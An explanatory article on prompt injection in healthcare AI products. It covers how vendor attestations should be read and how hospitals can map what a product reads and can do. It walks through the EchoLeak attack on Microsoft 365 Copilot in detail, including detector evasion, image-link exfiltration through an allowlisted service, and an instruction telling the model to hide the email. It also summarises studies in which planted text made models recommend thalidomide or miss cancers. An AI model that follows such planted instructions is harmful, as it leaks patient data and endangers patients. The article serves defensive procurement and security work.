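# Prompt injection, input validation and vendor attestation in healthcare AI

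## What prompt injection is and what an attestation is

Prompt injection is text supplied to a language model application that makes the model depart from what its developer or user intended. Hospitals now use products built on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, to summarise letters, answer patients' messages and draft notes. The injected text can be in anything these products read. An attestation is a signed statement, made by the vendor or an independent examiner, that specified facts about a product are true. A vendor may give a hospital an attestation as evidence that its product is protected against prompt injection. The claims that can truthfully be made in it depend on how the attack works.

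A hypothetical referral assistant reads 200,000 incoming documents a year, looks up each patient's chart in the electronic health record (EHR), and drafts summaries and proposed orders.

### How the application builds its prompt

When a clinician asks the assistant for a summary, the software around the model assembles a single piece of text. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to summarise the letter, give the reason for referral first and list the medicines. The software then adds the clinician's request, followed by the letter and whatever the chart lookup returned. It often uses a template with blanks for the parts that change. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of one such template format, describes the result as "one flat token stream", from which the model has to infer which parts carry authority.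 A token is a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it.

Suppose a cardiology clinic's letter ends by asking whoever summarises it to open the summary with the clinic's new telephone number. The clinic means no harm and expects a medical secretary to read the request. A secretary would see that it comes from outside the hospital and decide whether to follow it. The model receives the request in the same stream as the system prompt and in the same sort of English, so its draft may well open with the telephone number. If it does, text in a letter has overridden the developer's instructions. A request to leave out an allergy would reach the model in the same way.

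*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar accident in a simulated email program. The researchers told Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to summarise emails and ignore any requests inside them. When a friendly note about a team event asked for a confirmation, the model issued the command to send one. The researchers then measured this tendency on 9,160 test items. Each item paired a task with a passage of text and added a stray question with a one-word answer, such as what a group of crows is called. They put the question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once inside the passage, where the model should only process it as text. Their separation score is the share of questions that a model left unanswered in the passage, out of those it answered among the instructions.

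Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, so even the best also answered more than a quarter of those questions when the questions appeared inside the passage. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect of better wording is now of more interest than the scores themselves. With a carefully written instruction to treat the passage as data, GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, though it still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. (GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items, which may have inflated its score.) Wording and training can make models much better at separating instructions from data, but none of the nine had a dedicated mechanism to enforce the separation.

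Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the gap to the way a model represents text. The model first uses a single lookup table to turn each token into a list of numbers, whoever wrote it, so the word "should" becomes the same numbers in the system prompt and in the cardiology letter. In later steps, the model computes its internal state as a weighted sum over the positions in the text, trusted and untrusted together, and a decision such as whether to search the chart is based on that sum. The model also receives position and role labels, but these are only clues to where the text came from, and a letter writer can imitate a label.

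### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the person using the application types or speaks the text. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks common software risks, includes cases where the user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident. In indirect injection, the text is in material that the application reads for a user, such as a letter, web page, image or record. Indirect injection is the larger worry for the referral assistant because its users are hospital staff, while the letters it reads are untrusted content, meaning input that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written or altered. Anyone who can get a document into the referral inbox can put text in front of the model.

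Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example by explaining how to make a poison. Sources disagree on whether it is a form of prompt injection. OWASP says it is. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description of prompt injection stayed close to jailbreaks, and that the 2025 edition distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect techniques. Zverev and colleagues treat jailbreaking as separate, because it depends on what the text asks for, while injection depends on where the text came from.

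Prompt injection and jailbreaking still overlap. A patient who talks a hospital chatbot out of its safety rules has performed both a direct injection and a jailbreak, and a letter can contain a jailbreak. But the clinic's telephone number breaks no safety rule, and a request to omit an allergy may look like ordinary editing. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved, and a vendor's figures on jailbreak refusals don't answer a question about injection.

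On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a passage submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation could make the model abandon the translation and print a phrase chosen by the passage's writer. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described this as a security flaw and proposed the term "prompt injection". The attacker was then assumed to be the user typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker places text in content the model will read. In one demonstration, text hidden from human visitors to a web page changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. The paper also listed email as a possible route for an attack, and a referral inbox is exposed in a similar way.

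### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers have known about for nearly thirty years and can now prevent. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website might look up a user by inserting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks in a fixed SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. If the rest is an instruction to delete the table of users, the database deletes it.

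Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the user's name and passes the name separately as a value. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database engine cannot run it and at worst searches for a user with that name and finds none.

An application that pastes a referral letter into a prompt also joins strings, so it is open to the same kind of attack as SQL injection, but a prompt has no placeholder to keep the data separate. In that first post, Willison wished for an interface with one input for the instructions and another for the data. A reader replied that an OpenAI model already offered two such fields, and that injections in the data field still worked on it. Goodside tried wrapping the passage as a quoted string, but Brian Mastenbrook got past this with a passage that imitated the end of the quotation and the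 start of a new example. The model interprets a quotation mark like any other token in the prompt, without the fixed grammatical role it has in SQL.

Within the week, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current kind of model.

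Three years on, researchers are still trying to add the boundary from outside. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *LTBD* (October 2026) trains four special markers to enclose the trusted and untrusted text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Such markers may help a good deal, but a model trained to follow them gives a weaker assurance than a database engine that cannot run the value.

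### The confusable deputy

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) based its December 2025 advice on this difference. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that databases treat commands and stored values as different kinds of thing, so a good fix for SQL injection enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. Detecting injections, training the model to prioritise instructions and marking out the data are all attempts to add one. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that programmers eliminated SQL injection.

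The post instead compares prompt injection to a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six national cyber agencies including the NCSC, describes a procurement agent (an agent is a language model application that can call tools) with broad access to finance and email. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The referral assistant is in the same position because it has access to the EHR that the author of a letter lacks.

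Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the aim has to shift to making attacks less likely and less damaging. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model. Another rule, which the post takes from an online discussion, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may be a poor use for a language model, and buyers should beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

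This argument rests on how present models work, and its author hedges it. Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, have tried to turn it into a theorem. They consider a detector that inspects part of the model's internal state and must decide whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate any detector could reach is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of state look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector is wrong one time in a hundred. They add that training covers a finite number of phrasings, whereas an attacker has endless ways to encode the same content, and conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee perfect protection.

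The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. The overlap is obvious for raw tokens, since letters and instructions use the same words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper states where the model's decisions form. The assumption is plausible, but even if it holds, the theorem does not show how often a good defence would fail. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides what it may do. This exemption matters most to a hospital because a rule in the EHR that bars the assistant's account from signing orders holds whatever the model does.

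Developers with products to sell have come to much the same view. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", a statement from *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about its own web browser. However, few attacks have been recorded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put the weakness at the top of OWASP's list for the third year running in August 2026, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting it hard, so that few clear cases become public. That may be right, but it may also be that few attackers have tried yet. Either way, a vendor's record without incidents is weak evidence that its product would withstand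 an attack.

### What an attestation is, and five things a vendor may offer

Even if nobody can truthfully attest that a model is immune to prompt injection, a vendor can still attest to narrower facts, such as that a filter is switched on, that the assistant cannot send messages, or that a given test gave a given result. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such statements, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. Every attestation has a scope, which is the range of things it covers. The standard allows requirements to be general as well as detailed, so a vendor can attest to something very vague without misusing the word. An attestation does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

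The standard also sorts attestations by who makes them. A declaration comes from the provider, and a certification comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. If the vendor hires a consultant and controls the work, the result still counts as the vendor's own, even if it is on the consultant's letterhead. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, rejects the term "self-certification" because readers might think a certification body did the work.

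In practice a vendor may send any of five things, and only some of them are attestations in the standard's sense.

| What the vendor sends | Who stands behind it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own signed statement | The vendor | The vendor has committed itself to the facts listed | Whether anyone else has checked them |
| An independent examiner's report | An examiner outside the vendor's control | The examiner did the work described and reached the findings given | Everything outside the scope, and any later change |
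| A certificate | A certification body | The body decided that a named object met named requirements | Resistance to injection, unless the requirements cover it |
| A test report | Whoever ran the test | A stated version gave stated results under a stated procedure | Attacks that nobody tried, and other configurations |
| A machine-generated record | The operator of the system that wrote it | A control ran on a given input at a given time, provided that nobody has altered the record | Whether the control reached the right result |

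The vendor's own statement is the easiest to dismiss, but it can be quite useful because the vendor knows the system prompt, the filters and the permissions. A signed list of precise facts gives the hospital something to check and to write into the contract. An examiner's report adds a second review, but only of what the examiner agreed to look at. Even an excellent report on the vendor's data centre may contain nothing about what happens when the assistant reads a letter.

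Readers can also misunderstand what a certifier examined. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates; outside certification bodies do. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, notes that people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, which are how an organisation runs its affairs. The certifier may therefore have examined the company's procedures for handling security but not the assistant itself.

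A test report is more relevant, because testing, as the standard defines it, determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure. The report does not include a decision that the result is good enough. If 6 of 500 attempts made the referral assistant omit an allergy, the hospital would still have to decide whether an attack success rate of 1.2% is acceptable. That rate applies to the configuration the testers used. The standard also separates verification, which confirms claims about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. A report can pass verification and still provide little evidence that its claims are plausible for a hospital with different letters and permissions.

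Unlike the other four, a machine-generated record is necessarily evidence about real traffic. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, partly because failed calls may expose an attacker who is still practising. Such records have limits. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, the audit logs looked legitimate because the fraudulent actions ran under the trusted agent's identity. Similarly, the log could accurately show that the filter scanned the cardiology letter at 09:14 and let it through, and the draft would still open with the telephone number.

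## Mapping what the product reads and what it can do

A hospital can't easily judge a vendor's filter log or test report until it knows what the product reads and what the product can do with the result. The hospital can work this out before reading any certificates by having a clinician who knows the workflow and an engineer who knows the interfaces go through the vendor's documentation and answer five questions.

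1. What text, images and audio reach the model? Include whatever the software adds out of the user's sight, such as chart lookups, file names and earlier messages. The surest way to find these is to ask the vendor for one complete prompt, as assembled for a test patient.
2. Who could have written or altered each of them? Trace the words back to their author. A letter stored in the EHR still came from outside the hospital.
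3. What data can the product reach? Count everything its account has permission to open, even if it normally opens one chart at a time.
4. What can it do? Count its tool calls, and also what the surrounding software does with its output, such as saving it, sending it or loading an image from a web address in it.
5. Who sees the output before it takes effect, and what do they have in front of them when they check it?

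The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers similar topics for US hospitals. The council (HSCC) is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its guide divides the life of a product into phases numbered 0 to 6 and puts threat modelling in Phase 3, after the contract and before the product goes live. A hospital that waits until then may learn only after signing that the product reads faxes from unknown senders. The guide's Phase 0 template, which a hospital should complete before signing a contract, already has fields for data flows, integrations and human oversight. A hospital can answer the five questions in Phase 0 and correct the answers in Phase 3, once its engineers have the product running in a test environment.

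### Five product types

Phase 3 of the guide lists attacks under four integration points: EHR integrations, clinical decision support, patient-facing chatbots and ambient documentation. It has no entry for image readers and treats agents separately.

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Its main input is sound, so anyone the microphone picks up can supply text, including a relative or a voice on speakerphone. Many scribes also read earlier notes. For scribes, the HSCC list includes injection by spoken command, leaks of sensitive conversation and unauthorised aggregation of data. The clinician who signs the note was in the room, so they are unusually well placed to review it, though less so if they sign twenty notes at the end of the day.

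A patient chatbot reads whatever the user types, and the user may not be the patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which Tse and colleagues gave GPT-4 portal messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from their proxies, together with problem lists, medicines and laboratory results. The model recognised a proxy as the writer 76% of the time. The HSCC entry for chatbots covers injection to gain unauthorised access to data, social engineering and privacy violations in conversation. The patient sees the chatbot's reply at once, and no member of staff may ever see it. A product that drafts replies for clinicians to send can look similar in a brochure, but its output goes to a clinician first. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had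 to edit such drafts before sending them.

A chart or document summariser reads text from the most sources, since a chart can hold notes from every department, letters from other hospitals, patients' questionnaires and text from other AI products. The risks in the HSCC entry for EHR integrations apply: manipulated prompts that extract patient data, unauthorised access through AI-assisted queries, and patient information leaking into responses. A clinician checks the output, but people use summaries to avoid reading the original, so omissions are very hard to notice.

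Besides the picture, an image reader can receive words burned into the image, fields in the file header, the clinician's request and earlier reports. Scans imported from another hospital bring all of this with them. Prompt injection is a concern if a language model processes any of this text. A classifier that can only return one of ten labels has no instructions to override, though altered pixels may still mislead it. The closest entry in the HSCC guide is clinical decision support, which includes adversarial inputs that lead to misdiagnosis. The guide also tells hospitals to adapt its threat modelling to imaging systems.

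The list of inputs for an agent with EHR access keeps growing, because each new tool returns new text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, links the growth of the attack surface to broader tool access and external data sources. HSCC tells hospitals to treat agents as a new category of insider, and considers an agent with EHR access and excessive permissions functionally equivalent to a compromised insider with access to clinical systems. It also says that AI in healthcare should only recommend medication changes and leave people to carry them out. Question 5 matters most for this product type, because an agent's action can take effect before anyone has seen it.

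### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of answers are much worse than others. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination that lets an attacker steal data: the product has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then place instructions in the content, and the model may collect the private data and send it out.

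The outbound channel is the easiest part for vendors and buyers to overlook. A product that cannot send email may still have one, because a web address can carry data. If the model writes a patient's diagnosis into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the server's log records the diagnosis when a browser requests the image. Calls to other web services and links that the user clicks can leak data in the same way.

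Willison lists fourteen such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which they seem to have found easier than stopping the model from following the instructions. The outbound channel is therefore a good place for a hospital to start, and an engineer can check it without any knowledge of language models.

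### EchoLeak as a chain of conditions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions, had all three properties and several layers of defence. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make it leak data without the victim clicking anything. They reported the attack, which they called EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It was not a healthcare incident, and Microsoft has confirmed that it affected no customers, according to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

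The attack worked only because several conditions held. First, an outsider had to get text into the employee's mailbox. Anyone could do that by sending an email, and few organisations could refuse email from strangers.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. The researchers wrote one long message in sections, each titled as a guide to a common office subject such as leave of absence, and repeated their instructions in every section, so questions on various topics retrieved the message. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at this step. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

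The message also had to get past Microsoft's injection detector, a classifier that looks for planted instructions. The researchers phrased everything as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The cardiology clinic's harmless request about its telephone number is phrased the same way. A better detector might have caught the email, but Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect.

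Next, the model had to follow the email's instructions to add the most sensitive information in its context to a web address. Marking the email as untrusted text might have made this less likely. Keeping confidential files out of the same prompt would have left much less to steal.

The address then had to remain in Copilot's answer. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites, but its filter missed an alternative notation that puts the address on a separate line. A filter that checked every address, whatever the notation, would have removed it. Someone still had to click the link, so the researchers had the model write an image in the same notation, since browsers fetch images automatically. If the chat window had not loaded remote images, the attack would still have needed a click.

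Finally, the request had to leave the browser. Copilot's web page could load images only from a list of permitted domains, which did not include the attacker's server. The researchers searched the list for a service that would forward the request. One route through SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to a site. A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address it received and needed no action from the victim. Removing that service from the list, or restricting what it could fetch, would have closed that route.

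The email also included an instruction never to mention the email, giving compliance as the reason. The instruction was not needed for the theft, but it hid the source from the user.

Reddy and Gujral predict which controls would work against each step. They expect a strict list of permitted domains to stop the automatic leak, and labels on untrusted text to fail if used alone. They reasoned from published descriptions and ran no experiments. Their predictions are also not entirely consistent. In their table, they count retrieval that uses only internal sources by default as failing to stop the leak, although they claim earlier that separating outside mail defeats the attack. Perhaps they assume that users will override the default. For these reasons, their ranking is best read as a list of controls to investigate.

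Ravia adds that the discoverers knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding existing defences inadequate. But the repair is consistent with the claim, because Microsoft made it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. A hospital in the same position would depend on the vendor at nearly every step, so its map should record who controls each step.

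### Why clinical harm needs less

An attacker who wants to harm a patient can stop much earlier in the chain. Suppose text in a referral letter leads the assistant to write that a patient has no known allergies. The attack requires a product that reads the letter and a clinician who believes the draft, but no private data or outbound channel.

In *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out "even nastier" risks from models with tools. He preferred Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which broadens the outbound channel to include any ability to change a system's state. Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads untrusted input and has access to sensitive data or systems should not also change state or communicate externally in the same session without supervision by a human or another reliable check.

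The referral assistant would satisfy this rule, because a person approves its drafts. But Meta states that the rule does not cover "lower consequence outcomes", and gives misinformation in the agent's response as an example. Ranking misinformation that low is reasonable for a travel assistant, but in a hospital a wrong line about allergies can kill a patient. Approval by a person helps only if that person notices the error.

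People often fail to catch an AI product's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions came from a simulated system with a deliberately high error rate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites similar evidence for language models, from a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated suggestions, even when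 the model was wrong.

A trial in real clinics gives some reason to doubt that this happens routinely. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans. They considered this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the model's content. The result is reassuring about everyday use, but the comparison looked for systematic differences across many notes and would not reveal one false allergy entry in one chart. In its map, a hospital should count a reviewer as a real but imperfect safeguard and record what that reviewer can see.

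### The map for the referral assistant

Suppose the referral assistant receives documents by fax, secure email and an upload page for outside practices. The software converts each document to text, finds the patient, retrieves the chart and has the model draft a summary and any proposed orders, such as a blood test or scan. A referral nurse approves the summary and uses it to decide how urgent the appointment is. A clinician signs or rejects each order. The assistant cannot sign orders or send messages.

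Its inputs, for questions 1 and 2, are as follows.

| What the model reads | Who could have written it | How the hospital should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and templates | The vendor's staff | Trusted, but an update can change it |
| The user's request | Hospital staff | Trusted, unless staff paste in outside text |
| Referral letter | The referring clinician, their staff or software, or anyone able to fax or upload a document | Untrusted |
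| Attached results, scans and photographs | Other hospitals, laboratories, patients | Untrusted, including print too faint for a person to notice |
| File names, cover sheets and subject lines | The sender | Untrusted |
| Chart notes and medicine lists | Hospital staff, and outside organisations whose documents staff have imported | Mixed, so the software needs to record the origin of each item |
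| Portal messages and questionnaires in the chart | Patients, relatives, anyone using their account | Untrusted |
| The assistant's earlier summaries | The model, working from any of the above | No more trusted than the documents behind them |

Any of these inputs can affect anything the assistant does, because the model reads them all in one stream. The answers to questions 3 to 5 therefore go in a separate table.

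| What the assistant can do | What it can reach | Who sees it first | What injected text could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a chart | Every chart its account can open | Nobody | Another patient's data enters the draft |
| Draft a summary | The documents and the retrieved chart | The referral nurse, who may not open the letter | A missing allergy or a false level of urgency |
| Propose orders | The hospital's order catalogue | The clinician who signs | A wrong or needless order |
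| Display the draft on screen | Any web address in the draft, if the viewer loads remote content | Possibly nobody, since the browser may load an image first | Patient data leaves the hospital |
| Save the approved summary | The patient's chart | The nurse who approved it | Later readers, including other AI products, take a false statement as the hospital's own |

Two cells depend on details that a brochure is unlikely to cover. The first is the chart lookup. If ordinary software matches the patient's name and date of birth and passes a single chart to the model, a letter's author cannot easily get another patient's chart opened. If the model chooses the search terms, the author has some influence over which chart it opens, limited only by the account's permissions.

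The assistant has private data and reads untrusted content, which are two of the three conditions in the lethal trifecta. The third is a way to send data out. The vendor may truthfully state that the assistant cannot send messages, but the screen would still provide that channel if the viewer loads remote images, as it did in EchoLeak. Orders may provide it too, because free text in a signed order for an outside laboratory leaves the hospital. The hospital should assume that the channel exists until the vendor has shown otherwise.

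The map should also include the reviewer's time. At 200,000 documents a year and 250 working days, the assistant handles 800 a day. If checking a summary against its letter takes two minutes, checking them all takes nearly 27 staff hours a day. A hospital with one nurse on the referral desk is not checking every summary, even if its policy requires it, and should record the share of letters the nurse actually opens.

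### Sorting products by impact

The map shows where an injection could do damage, which a hospital can rank as low, medium, high or critical using the levels in the HSCC guide. The level determines how much evidence the hospital should require. At the high level, for example, the guide adds formal evaluation results for the intended use, tested fallback procedures and its full vendor questionnaire. At the critical level, it adds a documented clinical safety case and asks the hospital to consider independent validation. The level is separate from regulatory status, and the guide cautions that a regulator's approval does not ensure that a hospital has dealt with the risk.

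The guide also offers a score as an alternative to judging by the definitions. The hospital gives 0 to 3 points for each of five dimensions: harm to patients from a wrong response, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of the data, and risk of unequal effects across groups. A total of 0–4 is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–15 critical. The referral assistant might score 3, 2, 1, 3 and 1, for a total of 10, which is high.

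The score can understate the risk of data theft. A tool that only searches records might get 3 points for sensitive data, 1 for autonomy and none for anything else. Its total of 4 would rate it low, even if one injected document could expose thousands of charts. The guide's definition of high impact includes errors that affect multiple patients. When the score and the definition conflict, the higher level applies.

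The guide also has triggers that automatically make a product critical. One covers any product whose failure could cause severe harm or death, which is hard to apply as written. Read literally, it includes almost everything that mentions a medicine, yet the guide's examples of medium impact include decision support where the clinician makes the final decision. One workable interpretation is that the trigger applies when a failure could reach the patient before a person has had a realistic chance to catch it. A hospital that adopts this interpretation should put it in writing.

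With that reading, the rule is to start at the top of the table below and stop at the first level that fits any part of the workflow.

| Level | Choose it if | Products likely to fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The product makes autonomous or near-autonomous decisions that affect life, safety or the whole organisation | An agent that places orders without approval; an image reader that issues diagnoses without a physician |
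| High | It substantially influences important clinical or financial decisions, its errors could affect several patients, or it meets all three conditions for data theft across many charts | A chatbot that triages symptoms; a summariser whose readers seldom open the source |
| Medium | It supports decisions, and a person reviews every output and can correct it | A scribe whose notes the clinician reads in full before signing |
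| Low | Its failure would not affect care, safety or significant sums of money, and users easily spot errors | A tool that suggests times for staff meetings |

The referral assistant is rated high risk because the nurse uses its summary to decide how soon a patient is seen. The rating would rise to critical if the hospital let the assistant order even routine blood tests without a signature.

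## What attacks on medical AI systems have shown

A high rating assumes that planted text can change what the model writes. Several research groups have tested this on medical tasks, and the planted text changed the output in most of their experiments. Some experiments let the attacker rewrite the patient's message or the developer's instructions, while others let the attacker supply only an image or a document. A hospital needs to know what access each experiment gave the attacker so that it can check its own map for anyone with the same access.

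### Rewriting the patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated patients asking chatbots for advice, and their injections succeeded in 94.4% of the attacked conversations. The researchers' program added instructions to the patient's ordinary message before the model received it. A malicious browser extension or compromised plug-in could do the same without the patient noticing.

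The main experiment had 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation. The program altered the third turn, in which the patient asks for treatment, and the researchers judged the recommendation in the fourth. In seven scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to make a poor treatment seem reasonable, such as red ginseng for diabetes. In the other five, which a panel of clinicians had rated extremely harmful, it cited invented research or guidelines. In one of these five scenarios, the text supported thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

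The researchers ran every scenario on three small commercial models, three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. Only 4 of the 108 controls contained an unsafe recommendation. The patient asked in the fifth turn whether the treatment was safe, and in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations the model still recommended it in the sixth turn.

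The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the extremely harmful scenarios, or 33 of 36 conversations. But there were five such scenarios with nine conversations each, for a total of 45. The only failed attacks reported among them are the three in which Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, so the success rate should be 42 of 45, or 93.3%. The paper gives that figure for the less dangerous "high harm" group, so the two rates seem to be swapped. The paper's conclusion still holds, but a vendor or hospital that quotes the 91.7% should know about the discrepancy.

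In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using code in the browser to put hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four. In Claude's fifth run, the planted material appeared in its answers before the model corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the control runs. Five runs per model are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the larger models were vulnerable.

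The controls show that the injections caused the bad advice. The attacker's access is harder to accept as typical, because someone who controls a patient's browser could change the answer on the screen directly. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to planted text than of how easily an outsider can plant it. It also tested general-purpose models without a vendor's filters or a clinician to read the advice.

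### Rewriting the developer's instructions

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with even more access, who can edit the application's own prompt, which the user never sees. The researchers, based mainly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used GPT-4 to summarise 200 discharge notes from a hospital's critical care units, then asked several models about vaccination, medicines and diagnostic tests. They repeated the questions with a harmful instruction added to the application's prompt.

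Under attack, GPT-4o's recommendations of a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 88% of the patients to 6%. Its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%, and of MRI scans from 30% to 94%. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model that anyone can download, recommended the drug combination 86% of the time under attack, up from 3%.

In one sense the models were working as designed, since developers train them to follow the application's instructions. These rates are therefore weak evidence of what a referral letter could do, but they show how much damage a dishonest vendor employee, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, could cause by adding one line. Yang and colleagues recommend making all prompts visible to users, which is another reason to ask the vendor for a complete assembled prompt.

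Their results also show why an attack test needs a baseline. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients even without the attack. Reporting only the 0.5% rate under attack would make the attack look far more powerful than it was.

The same study covers fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This changes the model itself, so it is not prompt injection, but a buyer may see both in the same security report. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, GPT-4o recommended the drug combination for 60% of patients. It still scored 80.2% on a set of medical exam questions, against 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers, so a good exam score is not evidence that a model is free of tampering.

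### Text hidden in cancer images

An outside hospital cannot edit a model's system prompt, but the scans it sends could carry instructions to the model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. They asked four models to describe the images and added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared in the accompanying text, on the image itself, or on the image shown just before it. When it was on an image, the writing was large and clear, faint, or tiny. The researchers ran 594 attacks in all.

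| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The left-hand column matters as much as the right because it shows that the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of these visually obvious cancers even without an attack. A model with that miss rate is not ready to read scans. Clusmann and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much it raised the miss rate. Success rates ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o.

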